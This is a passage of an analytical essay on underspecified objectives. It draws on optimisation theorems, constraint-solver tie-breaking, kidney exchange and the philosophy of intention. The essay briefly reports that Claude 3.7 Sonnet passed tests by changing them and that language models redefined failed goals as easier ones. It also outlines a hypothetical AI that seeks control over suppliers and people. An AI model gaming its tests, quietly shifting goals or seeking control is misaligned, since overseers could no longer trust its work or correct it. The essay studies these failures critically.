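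The count also depends on how likely each option is to begin with. If half of the brackets a competent engineer would draw already meet the requirements, the objective settles only one bit relative to those drawings. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his figure requires some prior weighting of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, likewise assumes a default distribution, meaning what to expect if nobody acts or somebody takes a default action. It isn't obvious what that default should be for brackets.

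The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Of 25 bits, one might determine whether the bracket snaps, and the other 24 might determine its finish. The count is more useful for comparing two requests over the same list of options with the same weights. If a further requirement cuts the satisfying designs from $2^{25}$ to $2^{20}$, it settles five more bits.

### What happens to things the objective doesn't mention

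The number of designs that satisfy an objective does not show which one the search is likely to return. In some problems, the features that an objective omits all move in a predictable direction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing for only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

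The lens example shows why he wrote "often". Its sliders stayed fairly close to where they started because moving them further would not have reduced the error. Extreme values tend to appear when the things an objective mentions compete for resources with the things it leaves out.

Suppose the depot manager has ten hours of staff time a day to divide among deliveries, van maintenance and answering customers, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split is best:

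$$3\sqrt{10/3}\approx 5.48$$

If the manager's objective mentions only deliveries, the search puts all ten hours there, and the day is worth $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They assume that:

- The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better for her.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses up more of them.
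- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The objective mentions only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$. It rises with each of those and ignores the rest.
- The search keeps going until the objective is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these attributes were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the search could use to raise an attribute the objective does mention. That would increase the objective, so the search would not have finished.

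Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is not always a disaster. If the depot had been spending one hour on each activity and wasting the other seven, its day was worth 3. Even the search that puts everything into deliveries improves on that slightly.

Their second theorem gives the condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of value $u$, however low, the search will eventually bring the person down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described if and only if the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is *compact* for every $u$. Here, that means the set doesn't stretch off to infinity in any direction, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than $u$. Diminishing returns are usually enough to ensure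 this.

The square-root example can't show this, since hours can't go below zero. Suppose instead that there are two attributes, deliveries and the condition of the vans, which can total at most 10. An amount $s$ of either is worth $1-e^{-s}$, so no amount is worth more than 1, but each further unit of shortage does more harm than the last. An even split is worth about 1.99 in total. The vans' condition can go below zero, because the depot can strip some for parts to keep others running. If the objective mentions only deliveries and the vans' condition can fall no lower than −3, the search ends with deliveries at 13 and the vans at −3, worth about −18 in total. If the limit is −10, it ends with deliveries at 20 and the vans at −10, worth about −22,000.

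The damage may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but whose objective includes only the first two. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

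Real problems often break the assumptions. If well-kept vans deliver more parcels, a search for more deliveries will keep some maintenance. The model also leaves out everything the person is indifferent to, such as which driver works nights.

Unlike the lens problem, the depot problem has exactly one best answer, which matters for the dispute over ownership. The way to "get the most value from deliveries" is to spend ten hours on deliveries and none on anything else. The manager never mentioned maintenance, but her objective set it at zero, and any search that finds the best answer will return the same result whatever its inductive bias. The neglected vans are like the Outcome Pump's explosion, which the objective determined even though the user never wanted it.

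Asking for less can help by leaving time for other work. If the manager only wants deliveries worth at least 2, four hours are enough. The staff could split the other six equally between maintenance and customers, for a total of 5.46, or spend them playing cards, for a total of 2. Both schedules satisfy the objective, so the total now depends on which one the search picks.

Even a modest target can push something to an extreme if the system has to hit it exactly. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, imagines an AI that should produce 15 widgets and loses points according to the square of its error. If $v$ is the number produced, its expected score is

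$$-\operatorname{Var}(v)-\bigl(\operatorname{E}[v]-15\bigr)^2.$$

Once its average is 15, the system can still raise its score by making production less variable. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 widgets to 1 raises the score from −4 to −1. The post argues that a capable system would therefore seek spare capacity, control over its suppliers, and eventually control over any people who might interfere. How far it would go depends on the downsides of such control, which the formula leaves out.

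### Writing a fuller objective

A defender of the tool view can reply that the person should ask for more of what she wants. For example, if the technician also asks for equal settings, only $(1,1)$ satisfies the objective. The engineer could add 25 requirements that each halve the number of brackets that qualify. If the depot's objective includes maintenance as well as deliveries, the day is worth 4.47, and if it includes all three activities, the day is worth the full 5.48.

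The obvious difficulty with specifying an objective completely is the effort it takes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts. Both have to put what they want into terms that others can act on. Economists have long known that contracts leave things out, partly because thinking of everything and writing it down takes a lot of work.

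A nearly complete objective can be almost as risky as a short one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies whenever the objective omits at least one attribute, so an objective that covers 99 of 100 attributes still allows an arbitrarily bad result if the last one can fall far enough.

A person can also specify too much, though extra detail can help if they know which details matter. In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Supervised fine-tuning needed a particular label for each digit, so they arbitrarily chose one of the many correct labeling schemes. The fine-tuned network forgot more of an earlier task than one trained by reinforcement learning, which could use any correct labels. When they instead calculated the labels that would disturb the original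 network least, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to forbid the search from changing anything the objective doesn't mention. If the depot starts with one hour on each activity and seven wasted, a search for better deliveries can use only the wasted hours. It ends with eight hours on deliveries and one on each of the other activities, an allocation worth 4.83. But somebody or something has to know what the unmentioned attributes are to hold them fixed, and the list is presumably long.

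The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. Suppose the depot now spends 6 hours on deliveries, 3 on maintenance and 1 on customers. An extra hour would add the most value if spent on customers, so the manager makes customers the objective. If the search moves one hour there from deliveries, the total rises from 5.18 to 5.38. If she leaves it running, all ten hours end up with customers and the total falls to 3.16, so she has to change the objective in time. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the search wastes no hours and works slowly compared with her checks. If the search might waste hours, her only safe move is to switch the system off at once.

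This reply strengthens the tool view more than a longer initial request does, because each revision lets the manager approve or correct what the search has done so far. Revising takes her attention, though, and works only for what she can see. Watching her program's output would not have shown the programmer in the last section that the password wipe was missing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that we stop giving machines complete objectives. He would build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn about it from how people behave. The person then has to specify much less, but the machine, like Yudkowsky's genie, decides whatever the person left unspecified.

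### Choosing the method

Defenders of the tool view can also reply that the person can choose the search method as well as the objective. If the technician knows that gradient descent stays close to its starting point, and chooses it to disturb the sliders as little as possible, the difference between the settings is her doing too. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for neural networks in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, arguing that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution training finds and that researchers should design optimizers to produce the properties they want.

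The drawback is that she has to understand the method's bias, which can depend on details that look harmless. Suppose the technician enters the first slider's setting in centimetres and the second's in millimetres. The lens must still end up 2 centimetres forward, and gradient descent still starts from zero. But a change of one unit in the second setting now moves the lens only a tenth as far, so the method relies mostly on the first slider. It returns 1.98 centimetres for the first and about 0.2 millimetres for the second, instead of a centimetre each. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) reports a similar sensitivity in neural networks, whose way of resolving an underspecified task depends heavily on how the data represent it.

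For many methods, nobody knows the bias well enough to choose a method by it. Gunasekar and colleagues found that some methods, even on simple linear problems, do not find the solution closest to their start by their own measure of distance, which is the solution one would naturally expect. Pascanu and colleagues call for more research into the biases of existing optimizers.

Most people who use AI systems have less choice than the technician. Someone who asks a commercial language model for a bracket design didn't pick the optimizer that trained it, and the company that did may have picked it for speed.

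## Constraint solvers and programs where any valid answer is acceptable

The engineer who asked for a bracket left 25 decisions open because specifying them all was too much work. In some kinds of programming, people leave decisions open on purpose and agree beforehand to accept any answer within the limits they set. That prior agreement makes this the best case for the tool view.

### Stating a problem and letting the computer solve it

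In *declarative programming*, the user describes what counts as an answer and the computer works out how to find one. *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail* (Freuder, 1997) argued that constraint programming brings computer science closer to this ideal. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007) explains that the user states constraints and a general-purpose solver finds values that satisfy them. A constraint is a relation, such as "no driver takes two routes on the same day".

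The logician Robert Kowalski summed up a similar division of labour in 1979 as "algorithm = logic + control". The logic is the knowledge about the problem, and the control is the strategy for using it. If a program lists every answer, its control affects only how quickly the answers appear and in what order. But most users want a single answer, and then the control also determines which one they get.

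Suppose the depot has a night, a morning and an afternoon route, and Ana, Bashir and Carol must take one each. Carol can't work mornings. Four rosters satisfy these constraints. A simple solver fills one route at a time, tries the drivers in alphabetical order, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. The result depends on which route it fills first:

- If it fills night, then morning, then afternoon, Ana drives at night.
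- If it fills morning, then night, then afternoon, Ana gets the morning and Bashir drives at night.
- If it fills afternoon, then night, then morning, it first gives Ana the afternoon and Bashir the night. That leaves only Carol for the morning, so it backs up, gives Carol the night and puts Bashir on mornings.

The constraints and the staff list are the same each time. Many solvers choose the order themselves, starting with whatever has the fewest remaining candidates, because this exposes dead ends early. Here they would start with the morning route and give it to Ana. Night and afternoon then have two candidates each, and a typical solver breaks that tie by taking whichever comes first in the input. So whether Bashir or Carol works nights may depend on the order in which the manager typed the routes.

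### Refinement

Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematics to prove that programs meet their specifications, define precisely when such differences are acceptable. A specification describes a set of permitted behaviours. Van der Meyden and Zhang's *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* defines a concrete model as a *refinement* of a more abstract one if it has fewer behaviours.

The common version of this idea represents each behaviour as a *trace*, a record of one run of the system. Let $S$ be the set of traces that the specification permits and $I$ the set that the finished program can produce. The program refines the specification if $I \subseteq S$. Now suppose somebody has proved that every permitted trace has some desirable property, and let $P$ be the set of all traces with that property. Then

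$$I \subseteq S \subseteq P,$$

so every run of the program has the property too. Programmers can therefore start from a loose specification and narrow it in stages without proving everything again.

If the depot's specification permits all four rosters, a program that always puts Bashir on nights refines it, and so does a program that always picks Carol. The manager agreed to both when she wrote the specification. The case for saying she agreed is stronger than it is for the programmer whose compiler deleted the password wipe, because she set these limits herself, while that programmer accepted a long list of rules somebody else wrote. It is also clearer than it is for an employer whose employee has only implicit authority.

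The tool view holds only if a specification's author left something open because she didn't mind. Its weakness is that the specification would look the same if she had never thought about it.

### Picking and choosing

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguished two ways of taking one option from several. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but take one anyway. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives an example of picking in which someone is offered a bowl of apparently identical candies, may take only one, and would rather have one than none.

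This supports the tool view considerably. If the manager is indifferent between the three drivers, the solver doesn't override any preference of hers when it returns Bashir. If she had written the roster by hand, she would also have had to pick one, and we would have learned no more about what she wanted. Defenders of the gap-filling view can still say that she didn't choose Bashir, but in that sense she wouldn't have chosen him by hand either.

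The solver may not have chosen him either. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that an agent facing a tie can create a reason for one option by an act of will, and that the tie-breaking mechanisms in current AI systems can't do this. If they are right, a choice that a person leaves unspecified can belong to no one.

Indifference can also come from ignorance. In a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, *Normal Rationality*, Pettigrew notes that picking is common partly because people often don't know how their options differ. Someone with a nut allergy is indifferent between two candies until she reads that one contains nuts. Likewise, the manager may say that any driver will do because nobody has told her that Bashir has started caring for his father at night. The solver's choice then displaces the preference she would have had if she had known.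 The tool view is well supported when the user would still be indifferent after learning what the search settled.

### A year of night shifts

Someone who is well informed and indifferent about each answer may still care about a series of them. Suppose the depot draws up a roster on 250 working days a year, and the same three drivers tie for the night route every time, so that choosing any of them gives the cheapest possible roster. If the software always takes the first name it finds, and that name is Bashir's, he drives all 250 nights. If it draws a name at random, each driver can expect about 83 nights, and will usually get between 68 and 98.

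Suppose the burden on a driver who works $n$ nights in a year is $n^2$, so the first night adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. On the first day the manager has no reason to prefer any driver, since the night route adds 1 whoever drives it. But if Bashir drives that night, he would add 3 on the second day, while the others would still add only 1. The manager now has a reason to prefer one of the others, but the software compares only that day's costs and still finds a three-way tie. By the end of the year the total burden is 62,500 with the fixed rule, about 21,000 with random draws, and 20,834 if the drivers take turns.

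She could solve this by giving the software the past rosters and asking it to spread the nights evenly. She could also choose a rule for breaking ties and not adjust each day's roster. Pettigrew calls this a second-order decision and gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup to avoid dithering. If the manager deliberately adopts such a rule, its results are much more plausibly hers than if the rule is a side effect of how the software reads a list.

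*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) distinguishes picking from randomizing, deferring and judging, which are other ways to act when reasons don't single out an option. A manager who leaves ties to a solver could easily think she has randomized when the solver is following the order of the staff list.

Asking for a random answer also leaves open how the software draws it. In the example with three routes, Carol drives at night in two of the four valid rosters. If the software draws one of the four at random each day, she can expect to drive 125 nights a year. If it draws the night driver at random first and then fills the other routes, she can expect about 83.

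Someone who later reads a year of rosters might also conclude that the depot prefers Bashir on nights. Pettigrew reports Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's point that this kind of inference is unsound, because the shopper's habit comes from indifference and doesn't show that she prefers left-hand cans. A machine that infers people's preferences from their behavior, as Russell proposes, would have to avoid the same mistake.

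### When each run is acceptable but the system is not

If a single run covers the whole year, a limit of 100 nights per driver is an ordinary property, because anyone can check it by reading that year's rosters. Other requirements can't be checked from one run, even with a complete record of it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study requirements on the whole set of runs a system could produce, which they call *hyperproperties*. These can express service level agreements and rules about the flow of secret information.

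Suppose a company promises that its website will respond in under a second on average. The specification allows responses of 0.5 seconds and 1.3 seconds, and an even mix of the two averages 0.9 seconds. A programmer then simplifies the system so that every response takes 1.3 seconds. This breaks the promise, but it is a valid refinement because the specification permitted every run that remains.

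Secrets can leak in the same way. Suppose either Ana or Bashir may drive at night, and Ana's personnel file may or may not contain a confidential medical note. The specification permits four runs:

$$S=\{(\text{no note},\text{Ana}),\ (\text{no note},\text{Bashir}),\ (\text{note},\text{Ana}),\ (\text{note},\text{Bashir})\}$$

A colleague who reads the roster on the wall can't work out whether there is a note, because either name is possible in either case. Now suppose the software breaks ties by taking the driver whose file has gone longest without a change. That is normally Ana. Adding a note changes her file, which moves her name below Bashir's. The program can now produce only two runs:

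$$I=\{(\text{no note},\text{Ana}),\ (\text{note},\text{Bashir})\}$$

Both runs are in $S$, so this is a refinement. But any colleague who knows how the software works can tell from Bashir's name that Ana has a medical note.

Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes the general problem. Refinement removes traces, and a hyperproperty that holds for a set of traces may fail for part of that set, so refining a secure system can make it insecure. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves *safety hyperproperties*, because their violations always show up in a finite number of partial traces, and removing traces can't create such a violation. Van der Meyden and Zhang examine which rules about secret information still hold after someone refines a system's scheduler, the part that decides which process acts next.

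"Either driver will do" is ambiguous, which is a problem for the tool view. The manager accepted either roster, whatever was in Ana's file. That doesn't mean she accepted every rule for choosing between them, and here the rule causes the leak. A defender could fairly answer that she should have included secrecy in the specification, but she would have to know that a harmless-looking tie can carry information.

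### Ties between patients

Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking need not be trivial, since it requires only that the reasons balance. In kidney exchange, a lot depends on how a computer breaks a tie. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't compatible with them. An exchange finds groups of these patient-donor pairs who can swap, so that each patient receives a kidney from another pair's donor. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants.

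There is often more than one such set. Suppose the first pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not with both, so one patient with type B gets no kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) note that the standard algorithm may return either solution, depending on details of the solver. They tested a way to break such ties using people's moral judgements.

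They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four patient characteristics that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. The characteristics people most often said it should consider were age (80 people), health-related behaviour (53) and general health (44). Whether a patient has dependents came next, with only 18. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

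The researchers turned the top three into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each should receive a single kidney. They favoured the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that profile's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

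To turn these answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile $i$ a score $p_i$ such that the probability of people preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i > j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

The top profile scored 1. The second, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but had a history of cancer, scored about 0.24, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first to the second about 81% of the time ($1/1.24\approx 0.81$). The bottom profile scored about 0.003.

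The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring the scores. It then searches for the solution with the highest total score, under the constraint that at least that many patients receive one. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked people whether, for example, two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

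They compared this with the standard algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about the same rate, while the adapted algorithm matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. The size of the scores hardly mattered, since replacing them with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed the results.

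The patients were simulated, and Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want doctors, patients and donors involved, and more than two possible ages. Still, the simulations show that breaking ties differently can greatly change some patients' chances of being matched without changing the total number of matches. An exchange that asks only for the most transplants hasn't specified how to break ties, but it would be strange to infer that it doesn't care who receives the transplants.

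The simulations don't show that human judgement breaks ties better than the solver does. The standard algorithm treated the profiles almost equally, and some people would prefer that to a rule that puts older patients last. But an exchange has chosen between these approaches only if it knew about the ties when it adopted one. Pettigrew makes a related point about criminal trials, where the presumption of innocence determines what courts do when the evidence is balanced. Letting each judge pick would be unjust, so society decides in advance, and it has substantive reasons for favouring the defendant.

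It also matters whose judgements break the tie. The weights in this study came from 289 strangers, so the allocation follows their preferences rather than those of the exchange's staff or patients. Some ties remain even with these weights, because two patients with the same profile have the same score.

### Objectives that form during the search

So far the manager and the exchange have had definite preferences, even if they failed to state them, but people often don't know what they want until they see some possible answers. In *Holy Grail Redux*, Freuder (2007) found progress toward his goals of ten years earlier disappointing. Most researchers had worked on faster algorithms, while he wanted more work on getting a complete and correct description of the user's real problem. He proposed a cycle in which the user describes the problem, the computer tries to solve it and explains how that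 went, and the user uses the explanation to improve the description. *Progress towards the Holy Grail* (Freuder, 2018) reported much progress and many remaining challenges.

In *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a framework in which a human expert and an AI agent construct the objective together while they construct the solution. The expert might begin with a general request for a program that does a certain job. The two then revise drafts, and the expert responds with comments, rankings or edits. The agent uses these responses to learn a preference model, which scores candidate solutions by how much the partners prefer them. The framework draws on decision-aiding research, which assumes that decision makers form their preferences about the options during the process rather than beforehand.

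Their paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. Part of their case for cooperation is that GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced, did badly on a coding task. But their point about objectives doesn't depend on weak models, since even a perfect programmer can't follow requirements that the client hasn't formed yet.

If they are right, permission given in advance may not last. The manager may sincerely say in January that any driver will do, then find in March, after reading two months of rosters, that she wants the night shifts to rotate. It seems reasonable to say that she permitted the January rosters and that later ones need to respect her new preference. She has to see the rosters to form that preference, which is a reason to show people drafts and alternatives rather than a single finished answer.

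The tool view is harder to defend when the agent helped form the new preference. Suppose the agent shows the manager only rosters that rotate the drivers weekly, and she comes to think of weekly rotation as what she wanted. She endorses the result and it meets her objective, but some of the direction came from the agent. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that building the objective together makes manipulation possible, and mention reports of language models that failed at a goal and redefined it as something easier. They suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in any conflict, and that a second agent, which the first can't manipulate, should alert the user to changes in the objective that the first didn't clearly communicate. The second agent would catch the first if it quietly dropped a requirement, but would help less if the manager had agreed to every change because of the examples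 she was shown.

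## Philosophical arguments about intending and foreseeing a result

A manager who agrees to everything her agent suggests has endorsed the result, but she may not have intended it when she made her request. Philosophers have studied intention closely because so much praise and blame depends on it. They have mostly considered people who choose their own means, rather than people who leave that choice to a search.

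### Results people intend and results they only expect

People intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. They merely foresee it if they expect it but act for some other reason. The chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* notes that a person can want a side effect without intending it. For example, someone who cycles to work to save money may be glad that it also keeps her fit.

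The *doctrine of double effect* gives this distinction moral weight. It holds that causing a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In the usual example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. The doctrine condemns the pilot who aims at civilians and may permit what the other one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence and gives a version by Joseph Mangan with four conditions:

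- The action itself is good or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- The person has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Not everyone accepts that the two pilots differ morally. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, reports that he looked for this intuition experimentally and found no evidence of it. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people's moral views may also affect what they call intentional.

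Suppose the depot's software returns a schedule that saves €60 by splitting Ana's day. She drives from six to ten, waits three hours without pay, and drives again from one to five. The rules on working hours allow this, and the manager never thought of it.

The split is how the schedule saves the €60, so it is not a side effect. But the manager didn't intend it as a means either, since it had never crossed her mind. This rarely happens when people carry out their own plans, because it is hard to use a means without knowing about it, but delegating to a search makes it common. Examples include Massalin's four-instruction signum routine, which was harmless, and the Outcome Pump's terrible explosion.

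The manager meets Mangan's condition about intention but fails the one about means, because the saving comes about through the harm to Ana. This is odd, since the two conditions usually give the same verdict for someone who chooses her own means. Strictly speaking, the doctrine doesn't cover the case, because it is about harms that a person foresees. The manager could not have predicted Ana's split shift, but she may have known that the cheapest legal schedule would probably be unpleasant for somebody, which is a reason to read the schedule before publishing it.

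Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped much of the later debate, held that people act intentionally when the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to what they are doing, and that it applies only if they know they are doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts one of her examples. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water contains poison and keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he doesn't intend or want to harm them. Before he learned about the poison, he was not poisoning them intentionally.

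Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with one written by a detective who follows the shopper. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when list and basket don't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket and the detective changes his list. The depot manager is like the shopper when it comes to cost, since she would reject the schedule if she found a cheaper legal one. But she learns who drives at night the way the detective learns about the groceries. If someone asks her why Ana's day has a gap, she has to work out the answer from the schedule, as any outsider would.

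### The closeness problem

The doctrine of double effect lacks a clear boundary between means and side effects. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, credits Philippa Foot with raising this *closeness problem*. Foot imagined explorers who have a stick of dynamite and are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the exit. Almost nobody would accept a claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and that his death is a side effect, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes this claim without also excluding cases the doctrine is supposed to permit.

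The manager would face the same problem if she had drawn up the split shift by hand. The €60 saving is what the depot would have paid Ana for those three hours, so the saving and Ana's unpaid wait are too close to separate, even if the manager says that she intended only the saving and that the wait was a side effect.

This argument is weaker against a manager who used the software, because closeness seems to matter only when the person sees the connection. Foot's explorers know what dynamite does, whereas the manager knew only that the software would look for savings. But if she reads the schedule and publishes it anyway, she is in much the same position as if she had written it.

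Bashir's night shift is not close to the saving in this way, since assigning Ana or Carol would have cost the same. The manager can therefore deny intending that Bashir drive at night, though she can hardly deny intending that somebody do so.

Warren Quinn instead asked whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something to further her purpose through their involvement, and whether they are harmed as a result. The harm itself need not be useful to her. The manager does worse on this test. She enters all her drivers' hours into the software so that it can save money by rearranging them, and the rearrangement harms Ana. A resident who wakes up when a van takes a new route has a weaker complaint, because the depot wasn't using him for anything. The distinction seems reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether the manager foresaw the split shift. Quinn thought that harming people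 by using them in this way needed a stronger justification, though he didn't think it was always wrong.

### Plans that a search fills in

Michael Bratman's theory of intention seems to support the tool view, because it starts from the fact that people intend things before settling the details. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His plan is *partial*, so he still has a problem to solve, and his other plans limit the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limo because he is meeting an old friend, so he compares a cab and a bus on speed, convenience and cost.

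If he takes the cab, the ride is clearly his own choice, even though his original plan didn't mention it. A defender of the tool view could argue that the depot was likewise the manager's own choice, because the manager's objective was a partial plan that the software filled in.

Unlike the manager, Bratman fills in his own plan. He chooses between the cab and the bus by weighing things he cares about, while the software weighs only what its objective contains and may break ties by the order of a list. He also rules out the limo because of a meeting he need not have written down. If the manager has promised Ana her mornings free for a course, the software can't take that into account unless it has the information. An AI agent that can read the manager's messages might find the promise, and would then fill in the plan more like the way the manager would.

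People who fill in their own plans also get chances to change their minds. Bratman describes arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. He argues that it can be reasonable to go in anyway, since reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans. If software had bought the tickets, he might never have noticed the price. A search that fills in a whole plan at once removes many of these chances to reconsider.

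Bratman's theory also provides tests for what a person intends. People who intend a result look for ways to achieve it, rule out options that conflict with it, and try to bring it about when the time comes. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) gives the example of a marathon runner who knows the race will wear down his sneakers. He works out how to get to the track by nine, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down, so he doesn't intend that result.

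The manager's aim of a cheap schedule passes these tests, but Bashir's night shift does not. She didn't look for ways to get him on nights, and she would happily have booked him on a course the next morning. If he calls in sick, she will take any driver at the same price. Once she adopts the roster, she does intend him to drive, and she may cancel any such course and give him the keys to the gate. But that later intention can't explain why the software returned his name.

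Perhaps the manager would have approved Ana's split shift if somebody had shown it to her beforehand, but that wouldn't mean she intended it. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Bratman allows that the pilot who bombs a munitions plant might also have bombed a school if that had been his only option, but holds that he doesn't intend the deaths of the children near the plant. Di Nucci considers this a problem for the doctrine of double effect, since under it we would judge two equally ruthless pilots differently because of the options they happened to have. At the depot, then, we can learn about the manager's values from what she would have accepted, but not about what she intended.

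Another of Bratman's examples fits the three-way tie. Someone with a gun faces two targets so close together that he can only aim at the pair. If he hits target 1, he has intentionally hit one of the two targets but has not intentionally hit target 1. Bratman contrasts him with a player who aims separately at each of two targets, knowing that he can't hit both. If that player hits target 1, he does so intentionally, because he was watching that target and adjusting his aim to it. The manager is like the man with the gun, since nothing in her request was aimed at Bashir.

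Peet (2023) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that an intention always relates an action to an alternative. On this account, the manager intends this roster rather than a more expensive one, but she doesn't intend Bashir rather than Carol. That removes much of the disagreement about Bashir, because the tool view is right about the first comparison and the gap-filling view is right about the second. Ana's split shift is harder to classify because it helps make this roster cheaper than the others.

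Bratman's remark about skill is the part of his work that best supports the tool view. A basketball player may know that his jump shot requires him to stop on his left foot, but he need not intend to, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. He may still stop on that foot intentionally. If using the software is one of the manager's skills, perhaps she splits Ana's shift intentionally too. However, Bratman thinks it fits best to call the stop intentional when the player notices which foot he is stopping on and has some reason to care, such as a recent injury. The manager may well care about Ana's day, but she didn't know about the split.

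### Getting the right result by the wrong route

A person can intend something and get it without having acted intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who plans to signal to an accomplice by shaking. The plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he didn't shake intentionally. Donald Davidson drew attention to such *deviant causal chains* in 1973.

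In other cases, the person acts as planned, but the intended result comes about in an unexpected way. Davidson discussed a would-be killer whose shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and his shot caused the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

Something similar could happen at the depot. Suppose the software crashes and prints last March's roster by mistake, and that roster happens to be the cheapest. The manager gets the result she asked for because she asked for it, but only by luck.

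Ana's split shift is different, because the manager planned to accept any legal saving the software found, and the split shift was one. The less a plan specifies about how a result will come about, the less events can deviate from it. Deviant chains therefore give the gap-filling view less support than they might seem to. But the manager wasn't trying to split Ana's shift, so the fact that the split fit her plan doesn't mean she split it intentionally.

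An AI coding agent that passes its tests by changing them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did, is a clearer case of deviance. The user wanted the tests to pass because the code worked, even if she never wrote that down. This suggests one way to separate specification gaming from a merely surprising, unforeseen means, which is to ask whether the route falls outside any plan the person had, including the parts she took for granted. But people can disagree about what she took for granted. Ana, for example, might say that any decent manager's plan excluded unpaid three-hour gaps.

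### A formal definition of intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns the idea of acting for the sake of a result into a calculation. If someone acts only to get a result, she should be willing to do something else if she would get the result anyway.

Let $a$ be what she does, $a'$ an alternative, and $U$ the value she places on how things turn out. Let $O$ be a set of variables, such as the cost of a roster or the name of the night driver, and let $O_a$ be the values those variables would have if she did $a$. Slightly simplified, she intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if, for some alternative $a'$,

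$$\operatorname{E}[U \mid a] \;\leq\; \operatorname{E}[U \mid a',\ O=O_a],$$

and no smaller part of $O$ would be enough. The expected values use her own beliefs about what causes what.

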